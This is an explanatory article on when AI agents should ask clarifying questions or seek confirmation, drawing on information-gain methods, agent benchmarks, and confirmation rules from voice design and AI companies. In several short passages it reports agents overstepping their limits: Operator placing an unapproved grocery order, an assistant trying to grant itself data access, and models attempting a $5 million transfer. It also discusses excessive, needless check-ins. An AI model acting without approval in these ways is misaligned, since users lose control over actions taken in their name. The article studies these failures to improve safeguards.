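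Here *G* is the user's goal, *A* is a possible answer to question *Q*, and the sum runs over all the answers. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ P(*g*) × log₂ P(*g*), summed over the possible goals *g*. It is zero when one goal is certain and one bit when the only two possible goals are equally likely.

Suppose the user's Friday calendar also lists a tennis court booking at 5 p.m. The assistant gives the restaurant a probability of 0.5, the meeting room 0.3 and the court 0.2, so the entropy is 1.49 bits. If the user always answers correctly, four possible questions compare as follows.

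| Question | Uncertainty left, on average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it a booking for this Friday?" | 1.49 bits | 0 |
| "Do you mean the tennis court?" | 0.76 bits | 0.72 bits |
| "Do you mean the restaurant?" | 0.49 bits | 1.00 bit |
| "Which booking do you mean?" | 0 | 1.49 bits |

If the assistant asks about the restaurant, she is equally likely to say yes or no. A yes leaves no uncertainty, while a no leaves the room at 0.6 and the court at 0.4, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The average entropy after her answer is therefore 0.49 bits, down from 1.49, so the question gains 1 bit of information. Asking about the court gains less because she will probably say no, which leaves the two most likely bookings still possible.

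With three bookings this takes a minute on paper. A real request can have any number of possible goals and answers, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, call the exact calculation intractable. They train a model to ask informative questions instead, using a reward that they can calculate when they already know the user's goal:

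Reward = (1/*L*) × [log P(true goal after the question and answer) − log P(true goal before)]

The reward is divided by *L*, the length of the written goal, so that long goals don't count for more than short ones. In the Friday example, asking about the restaurant doubles the probability of whichever booking she meant. It goes from 0.5 to 1 if she meant the restaurant, from 0.3 to 0.6 if she meant the room and from 0.2 to 0.4 if she meant the court. Doubling is a gain of one bit, which matches the table. Without the division by *L*, the average reward equals the expected gain, provided the probabilities are accurate. Staying silent earns zero, and a question whose answer makes the true goal look less likely earns a negative reward.

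In each round of training, the model proposes several questions at the same point in a task, and a second language model playing the user answers each one. The training then makes the model more likely to ask the questions that scored above the group's average. Deng and colleagues had to make the simulated user give details only when a question was specific and relevant, because otherwise the model could earn rewards by asking something vague.

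They tested the result on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with vague opening requests from the simulated users. The trained questioner, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, works alongside a separate agent. It learned only from retail tasks and was tested on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent, averaged over the two domains.

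| Who asks the questions | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.4% | 0 |
| The small model, untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| The small model, trained to please a judge of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| The small model, trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the user's full goal at the start | 18% | 0 |

Questions that a judging model rated highly made the agent do worse, while questions that revealed the user's goal helped. The improvement with this agent was only three or four of the 165 tasks. All five agents that Deng and colleagues tried did better with the trained questioner, which is more convincing. They completed 27.3 percent of tasks on average, up from 23.6. The last row of the table shows that the agent in the table failed 82 percent of the time even with nothing left to clarify, so misunderstanding the user accounted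 for only a small part of its failures.

Two features limit how much of this an assistant could use. Calculating the reward requires the user's true goal, which a developer knows in a simulation but rarely knows for real users. The questioner also steps in only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. That is fine if the agent starts by looking up Friday's calendar, but if it starts by cancelling the restaurant booking, the question comes too late.

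### How well models choose when to ask

Earlier chat models seldom checked their understanding without being told to, as Shaikh and colleagues (2023), among others, reported. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, summarize these findings: the models mostly did not perform grounding acts, and when they did, those acts only partly matched what people do. Newer models do ask for clarification, some fairly often, but they still tend to answer or act when they should ask.

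*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell when to ask for clarification during a conversation. Its 6,120 conversations begin with ambiguous requests of twelve kinds, such as "Tell me how to reach London", and continue with one of six types of simulated user. One type gives precise answers, one refuses to clarify, and the others are vague, off-topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong. At each turn, the model has to choose between asking and answering. The benchmark counts both answering too early (under-clarifying) and asking unnecessarily (over-clarifying) as errors. The ten models tested tended to under-clarify, and their choices got worse as the conversations went on.

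The answer key is fairly crude, however, because it depends largely on which user is speaking. The model should generally answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask another question after the other four. The sample request "I need the weather forecast for New York" counts as ambiguous because it gives no time. Most people would be happy with today's forecast, and if they aren't, they can say so in a few words. So some of the under-clarifying in this test may be good judgement about a mistake that is easy to correct. The rule for refusals has the opposite weakness, since an agent that is about to delete a file shouldn't go ahead just because the user declined to say which one she meant.

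*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can do damage. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other is the same except for one change to the instruction, the data or the tools, which gives the agent a reason to hold back. To pass the second task, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification without having carried out the action in question. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can't score above 25 percent.

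The reasons for holding back fall into eight categories. Two concern the request itself, which may lack a detail or have several meanings. For example, a user might ask the agent to send "the patient's record" without naming the patient, or say "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The other six include contradictory instructions, broken tools and conflicting evidence.

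The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4 percent. The average was 45.7 percent. Models did the task correctly 81 percent of the time when they should act, and correctly held back 59 percent of the time when they should not. They averaged about 51 percent on pairs with a missing detail but only 39 percent on pairs with an ambiguous instruction. This difference matters for confirmation because an agent can find a missing detail by checking for it, but an agent that has settled on one meaning of "clean up" may never notice the others.

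A model can do badly here because it can't tell the two tasks of a pair apart, or because it can but acts too readily. Liu and colleagues separate these causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. *d′* measures how well a model distinguishes tasks where it should hold back from tasks where it should act, and is zero when the model can't distinguish them at all. *c* measures which way the model leans, and positive values mean it leans towards acting.

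| Model | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are about equally good at telling the tasks apart, but GPT-5.5 uses a different threshold in the decision rule and needs stronger evidence before it holds back. Newer models have not steadily improved in both respects. GPT-5.5 tells the tasks apart much better than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's newer model is barely better at this than its predecessor and leans further towards acting.

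A model's lean toward acting is fairly easy to change. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' instructions telling them to check that a request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it was not. The share of pairs correct rose from 40 to 63 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 37 to 58 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Gemini 3 Flash also wrongly held back about twice as often, on 11.5 percent of the tasks it should have done, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no such lean, became too cautious. The paragraph's author knew what the test contained, so a designer without that knowledge would probably see smaller gains.

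*AgentAbstain* has no human scores for comparison, and each model attempted each task only once, so gaps of a few points between models mean little. The test also gives the same credit for refusing as for asking, and no user replies. A high score shows that an agent stops when it should, but not that it would then ask a useful question.

### How training shapes the choice

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on preferences. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. This could discourage the model from asking questions, because someone comparing "Where are you starting from?" with a full set of directions to London may well pick the directions, especially if they aren't the one travelling.

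Luo and colleagues give a similar explanation, that developers optimise models mainly for helpfulness and fluency. Deng and colleagues say that models learn to answer questions rather than to notice when they need to ask one. Neither group tested this by comparing models before and after preference training. Liu and colleagues offer indirect support, arguing that the change between the two DeepSeek models, greater eagerness to act with the same ability to discriminate, is what we would expect if training rewarded action.

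Training can also discourage a model from making assumptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in a post about trustworthy agents that it constructs ambiguous situations for Claude during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. It also trains Claude using a written statement of the company's principles that encourages the same habit.

Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle, and describes the difficulty as teaching the model to tell them apart. In the Friday example, the assistant can look up who is on the project team and whether the restaurant charges for late cancellations, so asking her would be tiresome. It can also search her email for hints about which booking she meant, but if it finds none, only she knows the answer. Neither *u* nor information gain captures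 this distinction on its own, because both can be high for something the assistant could have found in the calendar.

As evidence that the training works, Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the extra check-ins were necessary or how often Claude would have checked in without the training. *AgentAbstain* provides some independent support. The three Anthropic models it tested lean towards action less on average than OpenAI's or Google's, although the results don't identify which part of the training is responsible.

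### Learning from other people's conversations

Madureira and Schlangen argue that a model can't learn well when to ask for clarification from transcripts of conversations in which people did or did not ask, because a model trained this way is an overhearer. The people in the conversation knew what they had understood and how much it mattered to them. The transcript records only what they said, so it includes their questions but not the doubt that prompted them. It also doesn't show what would have happened if someone who asked had kept quiet.

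In a drawing game called CoDraw, one player describes a clip-art scene and the other tries to reconstruct it without seeing it. Madureira and Schlangen took 90 moments from recorded games and had three annotators decide what they would do in the second player's place. The original player had asked for clarification at half of these moments. One annotator asked 36 percent of the time and another 85 percent. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure fell to 0.06 when the original player's decisions were counted as a fourth annotator's.

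This was a pilot study with three people and one game, and the paper calls for a larger one. If the result holds up, one person's decision in a transcript is nearly useless as an answer key, because another competent person would often have decided differently. The decisions may still differ in quality, since some questions presumably saved a player from drawing the wrong thing and others wasted a turn. We can find out which by looking at what happened next.

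Madureira and Schlangen suggest that a model should learn by taking part in conversations, and note that this requires a good simulation of the other person. Deng and colleagues train their model this way, rewarding a question for what the answer revealed, regardless of what a human would have asked at that point. But the model learns the habits of a simulated user who knows exactly what she wants and answers every specific question, which real users are less likely to do.

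### Ambiguity and stakes

Most of this work measures only ambiguity. Matsnev's agent has to ask at *u* = 0.5 both when it is buying a shirt and when it is moving a mug, and all mistakes in his tasks are equally bad. Luo and colleagues also give every wrong choice the same weight.

Information gain leaves out stakes by design. Asking "Do you mean the restaurant?" gains one bit no matter how much harm a wrong cancellation would do. Suppose the user would lose half an hour to a wrong cancellation, as in the earlier example. If the assistant cancels its best guess, it will be wrong half the time, and she will lose 15 minutes on average. If it asks about the restaurant first and cancels the room when she says no, it will be wrong 20 percent of the time, and she will lose 6 minutes on average. The question saves her 9 minutes and takes ten seconds to answer. But if she could undo the cancellation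 in ten seconds, the question would save her only 3 seconds on average and wouldn't be worth asking. The value-of-information calculation by Paek and Horvitz accounts for this difference because it uses utilities.

*AgentAbstain* is the only one of the four studies that considers stakes. One of its eight categories covers serious and irreversible actions where nothing in the request suggests that the user has thought about the consequences. The example is "Post my salary details to the company Slack channel." The meaning is clear, so the agent should seek something closer to approval than to confirmation of its understanding. Models averaged about 36 percent on these pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 7 percent.

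Liu and colleagues also compared tasks in which the agent changes something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks in which it only reports information. An agent that weighed the stakes would hold back more readily before making a change. But in cases where the models should have held back, their replies signalled a refusal or a question about as often for changes (63 percent) as for reports (62 percent). The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows no sign of extra caution before changes. In one case, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

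None of these studies gives an agent the same ambiguous request twice, once where a mistake is easy to undo and once where it is not. That experiment would show directly whether an agent asks more when a misunderstanding would do more harm.

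## Judging the stakes of an action

Skantze could measure the harm of a misunderstanding in syllables because the worst HIGGINS could do was prolong a conversation. An agent's mistakes can range from a timer that rings late to an account that nobody can restore. Tests of language models so far give little reason to expect an agent to become more careful as the harm grows, so either a designer has to judge the stakes in advance or the model has to judge them just before it acts.

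### The four parts of the stakes

The harm from a misunderstanding depends on how large the loss is, how easily someone can undo it, who bears it, and whether someone notices the error in time to correct it. Assessing these separately helps because an action can look harmless on three and be dangerous on the fourth.

How easy an action is to undo depends partly on who has to undo it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant should prefer actions it can reverse itself to ones the user would have to reverse. For example, an agent that archives the wrong 200 emails can put them back, but if it unsubscribes the user from the wrong newsletter, the user has to find the sign-up page and subscribe again.

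Who bears the loss matters because the user can accept a risk only on her own behalf. If the assistant cancels Friday's dinner by mistake, five colleagues lose their evening, and none of them saw the confirmation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the statement of principles that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, lists eight considerations for weighing a possible harm, including its severity and reversibility, the number of people affected and whether consent was given. The list does not include whether anyone would notice the harm in time.

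Whether the user would notice a mistake is easy to overlook. Google's *Confirmations*, a page of design advice for developers of voice applications, gives an example in which an assistant sends a message to someone called Lola without first telling the user what the message will contain. If the text is wrong, the user will find out only if Lola mentions it.

A simple formula shows how these parts interact:

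Stakes = *q* × repair + (1 − *q*) × loss

Here *q* is the chance that someone notices the error while it is still reversible, "repair" is the effort of reversing it, and "loss" is the harm if nobody does. Both should include the burden on other people. In an invented example, an agent archives 200 emails that the user wanted to keep in her inbox. Restoring them takes a minute, she would lose two hours doing without them, and there is a 90 percent chance that she notices in time. The stakes are then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 120, or about 13 minutes. If the agent deletes the emails permanently, *q* is zero and the stakes are the full 120 minutes. If a question takes ten seconds to answer and always catches the error, asking before archiving is worthwhile when the agent is wrong more than about once in 77 times, and asking before permanent deletion is worthwhile when it is wrong more than once in 720.

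The formula also shows why a designer shouldn't score the parts and add them up. An action that could cause a large loss has low stakes if an undo button reliably reverses it, but only if someone notices the error before the button expires.

### Four tasks compared

The table applies the four parts to some common tasks. The entries are judgements, and the last column assumes that the assistant is fairly confident of its reading.

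| Task | Size of the loss | Undoing it | Who bears it | Does the error show in time? | Depth of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a 15-minute timer | Small | One sentence | The user | Only if the assistant states the time | Implicit |
| Drafting an email | A minute of reading | Edit or discard it | The user | Yes, when she reads the draft | None |
| Sending the email | Trivial to serious | Usually impossible | The user and the recipients | Often only when someone replies | Explicit |
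| Deleting an online account | Everything stored in it | Difficult or impossible | The user and anyone who shares its files | Probably not | Full |

Setting a timer needs slightly more confirmation than writing a draft, although it seems more trivial. If a voice assistant hears "fifty" instead of "fifteen" and replies "Timer set", the user doesn't find out until dinner burns. Repeating the duration, as in "Fifteen minutes, starting now", takes a second longer and gives her a chance to correct a mistake. A draft needs no separate confirmation because it shows her how the assistant understood the request.

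Sending the same draft changes all four parts. The confirmation should therefore show the recipients and the text, since neither can be changed afterwards. A yes-or-no question such as "Delete your account?" gives too little information. The user needs to know which account the assistant means, what will be deleted with it, and whether a paid subscription will continue after the deletion.

The type of action is only a rough guide to the stakes. A mistake in a timer that reminds someone to take medicine can do more harm than a mistake in an email that says "See you at seven". An assistant may not know what the timer is for, so a table like this can supply a default but should allow exceptions when the context reveals more.

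### Lowering the stakes before asking

An assistant can deal with high stakes by asking for confirmation or by choosing a safer action. In a Model Spec example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest that it show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, and that it archive the promotional emails rather than delete them, so that she can recover them. OpenAI also recommends making a backup before an irreversible step, doing a dry run, and recording what was done and how to reverse it.

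This approach often works better than a question because it protects the user even from errors that neither she nor the assistant suspects. But the safer action may not do what she wanted. If she wanted to free up storage, for example, archived emails would still take up space. The assistant in OpenAI's example therefore tells her about the change and asks whether she agrees. If it had quietly archived the emails and reported that it had cleaned up her inbox, it would have created a new misunderstanding about what it had done.

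### Rules from voice design

Designers of voice systems had rules of thumb based on the same considerations before language models could act as agents. Google distinguishes confirming the details of a request, such as the colour of a pair of shoes, from confirming an action. It recommends confirming details implicitly most of the time, because users need that context to understand the reply. A ticketing assistant might mention "for 2 people" as it moves to the next step, then ask explicitly before buying the seats.

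Google reserves explicit confirmation for actions that would be hard to undo, such as deleting data or completing a transaction, and for details that would do a lot of harm if the assistant got them wrong. Such details include names, addresses and the text of messages sent on the user's behalf. Google advises using explicit confirmation sparingly for these details.

*Requesting confirmation*, from the speech recognition company Nuance, gives confidence a larger role. Nuance recommends implicit confirmation when confidence is high and an error would do little harm, since the user may not notice the error or be reluctant to correct it. It recommends explicit confirmation if confidence is low, if the application can't undo the action, or if a business rule requires it, for example before a payment.

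| Situation | Google | Nuance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary details, high confidence | Implicit | Implicit |
| Low confidence, little harm from an error | Usually implicit | Explicit |
| Deleting data | Explicit | Explicit |
| Making a payment | Explicit | Explicit |
| Sending a message for the user | Explicit, showing the exact text | Explicit if it can't be undone |
| Leaving the application | None | Explicit |

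Google and Nuance agree on the actions with the highest stakes but differ on low confidence. Nuance's rule treats doubt as a sufficient reason to ask, even when the answer hardly matters. Skantze's calculation supports Google's position, since under it, it was never worth asking HIGGINS's users to confirm that a building had two storeys, however unsure the system was.

Google and Nuance disagree about whether a voice application should ask for confirmation before it closes. Google wants it to close at once when the user says "stop" or "cancel", since the result makes it obvious that the system understood. Nuance lists "cancel" among the irreversible operations that need confirmation. What the user would lose can explain the difference, since confirmation is a nuisance when closing loses nothing but makes sense when it would discard a half-finished order.

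Nuance also warns that needless confirmation can double the length of an interaction, and it suggests checking related details together. Google asks developers to accept a correction in one step, so that a user can say "No, 7 AM" without starting again. This makes implicit confirmation safer because users can object more easily. Neither company presents measurements to support its rules, so the rules are best read as the experience of people who built many such systems.

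### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out principles for current assistants, including how to handle assumptions, questions and irreversible actions. The Model Spec passages cited here are from the version of October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. It lists changes concerning teenagers, false premises and other matters, but doesn't mention the rules for agents, though both revisions also included small edits. Anthropic published its constitution on January 21, 2026.

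| Subject | OpenAI | Askell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Make a safe guess where possible and state it | Find the most plausible reading without assuming too much |
| Clarifying questions | Ask where appropriate, but avoid trivial questions | Ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous, but not more than a simple task needs |
| Irreversible actions | Prefer reversible ones, and minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause | Count irreversibility towards severity, and avoid severe or irreversible harm even when a user asks for it |

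OpenAI's guidance on assumptions comes close to prescribing implicit confirmation. When a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should offer "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating assumptions" and ask questions as appropriate. Askell and colleagues focus on interpreting the request correctly. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

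The companies express similar concerns about unnecessary questions. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the preferences of an average, reasonable person. Askell and colleagues list excessive check-ins among the habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful". Neither company gives a number for how ambiguous a request must be before a question is worthwhile.

For agents, OpenAI adds that when the user's goals are unclear, the assistant should err on the side of "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". This is close to the expected-cost calculation but singles out irreversible harm. OpenAI also describes three situations that call for particular care: the instruction seems out of line with what the user wants, the user may have made a slip such as leaving out "not", or the instruction may have come from somebody else. In each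 case, the assistant has to notice that something is odd, and should then lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences.

The constitution differs most on requests that remain harmful after the user has confirmed them. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, even if someone asks. For such actions, confirming what the user wants doesn't settle whether the assistant should do it. Deleting a user's own old photographs would presumably fall well below that level of harm, so confirmation is still the natural safeguard for most everyday tasks.

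Askell and colleagues also suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, then choosing the reply that works best across all of them. They apply this to requests that some people might misuse, but it also works for ambiguous requests. OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task is "clean up my desktop", which an assistant takes to mean deleting all the files. Suppose 970 of 1,000 people who typed this wanted their files sorted into folders and 30 wanted them deleted. If the assistant sorted the files without asking, 30 people would spend perhaps two minutes each deleting them, an hour in total. Asking everyone a ten-second question would take nearly three hours. Sorting without asking is therefore better than asking, but deleting without asking would destroy the files of 970 people who wanted to keep them.

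Both documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### Fixed lists and case-by-case judgement

A designer can list the actions that always need confirmation or leave the decision to the model. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 to carry out tasks in its own web browser, relied heavily on fixed categories of actions. The *Operator System Card*, the safety report published with it, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among several safeguards. OpenAI (2025) kept the same approach when it moved Operator to its o3 model in May.

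The categories differed in how much they left to the agent. OpenAI wanted the o3 version to ask before finalising anything that affected the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. On certain high-risk websites, including email, the user had to watch it work. It was supposed to refuse some tasks even if the user approved them. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* gives banking transactions and decisions on job applications as examples.

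An unofficial copy of Operator's instructions, posted online as *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, contains a more detailed list. If the copy is genuine, Operator had to ask before the last step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions, appointments, messages and file moves. It was not supposed to ask about intermediate steps, such as putting an item in a shopping cart. Asking at the last step lets the agent show the user the final price and delivery date, which are available by then.

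A list of actions that require confirmation is predictable, so users know when to expect a question and developers can test whether the agent asks one. Most importantly, a list doesn't depend on the agent recognizing that it might be wrong. If every deletion needs a "yes", the agent has to ask even when it is wrongly certain which file the user meant.

Lists also put very different actions in the same category. Moving one file into the next folder and moving a department's shared archive are both "moving files". A list of every action that could do harm would produce many questions, and OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. A shorter list misses some harmful actions. For instance, an agent might change who can see a document without sending, buying or deleting anything.

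Judgement can adapt to such cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's guidance on side effects as considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well, because no single mechanical rule would cover every case. Askell and colleagues also generally prefer judgement, except where errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm rule would encourage manipulation.

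Permanent deletions and large payments often meet the first two of those conditions. In *AgentAbstain*, models did badly enough on serious and irreversible actions to justify putting these actions on a list for now. The list can set a minimum, and the model can choose a deeper confirmation when the circumstances call for one. For example, it could ask for a full confirmation before moving the shared archive, but it couldn't skip confirmation for a permanent deletion.

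### When the agent doesn't follow the list

A rule that the agent must ask before certain actions protects the user only when the agent follows it. The relevant measure is recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asks. Suppose recall is 90 percent and users approve 10 percent of the errors they are asked about. Confirmation then stops 81 percent of errors (0.9 × 0.9). Stopping more than 95 percent would require improving both rates, because perfecting either one alone would raise the figure only to 90 percent.

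Even a carefully measured recall can overstate how reliably an agent asks for confirmation. Tests usually consist of tasks in which the agent knows it is about to buy or delete something. But an agent that has misread a request may also misread what it is doing, for example by mistaking a button that places an order for one that displays the final price. If most of its failures to ask occur in tasks it has misunderstood, the agent will skip confirmation when the user most needs it.

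According to the AI Incident Database's *Operator* page, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices in February 2025, and it reportedly placed a $31.43 delivery order without permission. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before making purchases. The company acknowledged the failure and promised to improve the safeguard. The database has only one report of the incident, so it doesn't show how often this happened. The loss was small, but nothing in the account suggests that Operator would have stopped before placing a larger order.

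Putting the check outside the model is more dependable. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of a workplace assistant built to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

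Vuppala suggests having the application refuse changes that nobody has approved. The agent's connection can only check who has access, and a separate service, whose password the agent never sees, makes changes after someone approves them. An online shop could similarly accept an order only with a confirmation code generated when the user presses a button. Vuppala points out that this approval offers no protection if the agent can press the button itself. For riskier requests, he recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on the user's security key.

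### What a "yes" covers

When the software requires a confirmation, someone has to decide what that confirmation permits. Vuppala gives the example of a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for permission to view a customer's dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit. When she agrees, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action she permitted, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.

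Emily's agreement lapses if the agent doesn't use it. It doesn't cover another dashboard or a higher level of access, such as permission to edit. If the connection fails after the system has saved the request, the agent may resend the identical request, and the system returns the original tracking number without creating a duplicate. Vuppala's principle is that the record should state what Emily saw, and her approval should cover only that.

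Likewise, a user who agrees to cancel Friday's restaurant booking hasn't agreed to the email, because she hasn't seen who will receive it or what it will say. The assistant needs her agreement to the email too, and can ask for it separately or in one question that covers both actions.

Asking again about every small change would be tiresome, so the user can agree to limits instead of exact values. OpenAI calls this a scope of autonomy, and recommends recording the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before starting, the assistant lists the dates and the hotel area, says it assumes she prefers non-stop flights, and proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. The user never mentioned a budget, so the confirmation lets her correct a figure the assistant made up.

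Within those limits, the assistant can choose between two flights without asking. This table applies the same reasoning to other changes that might occur after a user says yes.

| What changes | Is a new "yes" needed? |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats an identical request after a connection failure | No, if the system prevents duplicates |
| The hotel price rises but the trip stays within the agreed budget | No |
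| The total goes over the budget | Yes |
| The user agreed to pay exactly $80, and the price is now $95 | Yes |
| The email will go to an additional person | Yes |
| "The project team" has grown from five people to forty since she agreed | Yes |
| Viewing access becomes editing access | Yes |
| The agreed deadline passes before the agent acts | Yes |

The growing team is the easiest of these to miss, because the words of the confirmation are still accurate. The user agreed to email "the project team", but she had five people in mind. Vuppala avoids a similar problem by having the system record a fixed identifier for the dashboard, since its display name could change. For an email, the assistant could save the list of addresses the user saw and compare it with the current list just before sending.

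OpenAI does not allow the assistant to go beyond the limits of a scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, and any agents it delegates work to must observe the same limits. If the only suitable flights bring the London trip to $4,100, the assistant should stop and ask. The user may miss a good fare as a result, but she can avoid this next time by agreeing to a higher budget.

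## What a question costs the user, and when to ask it

The examples so far have counted only the time a question takes to read and answer, roughly ten seconds. That estimate fits a user who has just typed her request and is still looking at the screen. If she has moved on to other work, the question also breaks her concentration. If she has left her desk, the assistant may have to stop until she comes back. If the questions keep coming, she may stop using it.

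### Four parts of the friction cost

How long a question takes to answer depends more on whether the user already knows the answer than on the question's length. She can answer "The room or the restaurant?" in a moment. "Which cost centre should I charge?" is hardly longer, but she may have to search her email to answer it.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seemed to compensate by working faster, and they experienced more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Measuring only completion time would miss this strain and make interruptions look harmless or even helpful. The study doesn't convert the strain into seconds that a formula could use, but it does show that a formula should give interruptions some weight.

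Waiting for an absent user mostly delays the task. Avrahami and Hudson found in 2006 that people answered half of instant messages within 15 seconds and 92 percent within five minutes. People may answer an agent more slowly than a colleague, and the slow replies add the most delay. If the remaining 8 percent took two hours each, they alone would add nearly ten minutes to the average wait.

Irritation is the hardest part to measure, and the studies discussed here don't show how many questions it takes before people abandon an assistant. The effect could still be large. Suppose an assistant saves a user ten minutes every working day, and an annoyed user stops using it for a month, losing 200 minutes. A question that raises the chance of this by just 0.1 percentage points costs her 12 seconds on average, which is more than the time she spends answering it. (These numbers are invented.)

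### Limiting the number of questions

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limit friction by giving agents an "interruption budget", a maximum number of questions per task. The budget covers clarifying questions, optional confirmations and suggestions that need a response. When it runs out, the software blocks further optional questions and instructs the agent to continue with the information it has.

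Exchanges that the rules of the job require, such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations, are exempt from the limit on questions. Without this exemption, an agent could use its last question on the colour of a shirt and then be unable to ask for confirmation before charging the customer's card. A message that combines a required exchange with an optional question still counts toward the limit. A language model classifies the messages, and it agreed with human annotators 91 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

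Counting questions treats a useful one and a pointless one alike, so Zhang and colleagues have another language model score each question. The scores give its attention cost:

Cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

Here *r*, from 0 to 20, measures how easy the question is to read and respond to, and *v*, from 0 to 10, measures how useful the answer should be. A question gets a high *v* only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. "The room or the restaurant?" might score 18 for *r* and 9 for *v*, for a cost of 1.2. "Who is on your project team?" might also score 18 for *r* but only 1 for *v*, because the agent can look up the team. Its cost would be 2.0.

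To check the formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75 percent of the time. Usefulness accounted for most of this agreement with the formula, while the number of words in the questions predicted their judgements little better than chance. The annotators were reading transcripts, though, so the questions did not interrupt their own work.

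Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 382 tasks in online shopping and in customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. A language model played the user and gave details only when the agent asked. The table shows average scores, some calculated from the published differences.

| Limit on questions | Optional questions per task | Attention cost saved | Task score out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
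|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 0% |
| One | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |
| Two | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| Three | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
| No limit | 2.84 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues report that agents limited to one to three questions keep 86 to 94 percent of the task score they get with no limit, but agents that never ask already get 72 percent. A one-question limit therefore loses half the benefit of asking (last column). Still, the early questions help most. Allowing one question raises the score by about 8 points per question asked, while the extra questions that agents ask without a limit add about 3 points each.

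The limit applies to the number of messages, and agents partly get around it by asking more questions in each one. With a limit of one message, they asked an average of 1.74 separate questions in 0.84 messages. This can be good for the user, who has to stop work only once, but a message with five questions takes more than ten seconds to answer.

With a one-question limit, agents made 3.7 exempt exchanges per task, over four times the number of optional questions. If each exempt exchange adds one unit of cost, the limit saves 38 percent instead of 73 percent. A designer who wants to interrupt users less therefore has to look at the mandatory confirmations too.

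### Choosing which questions to ask

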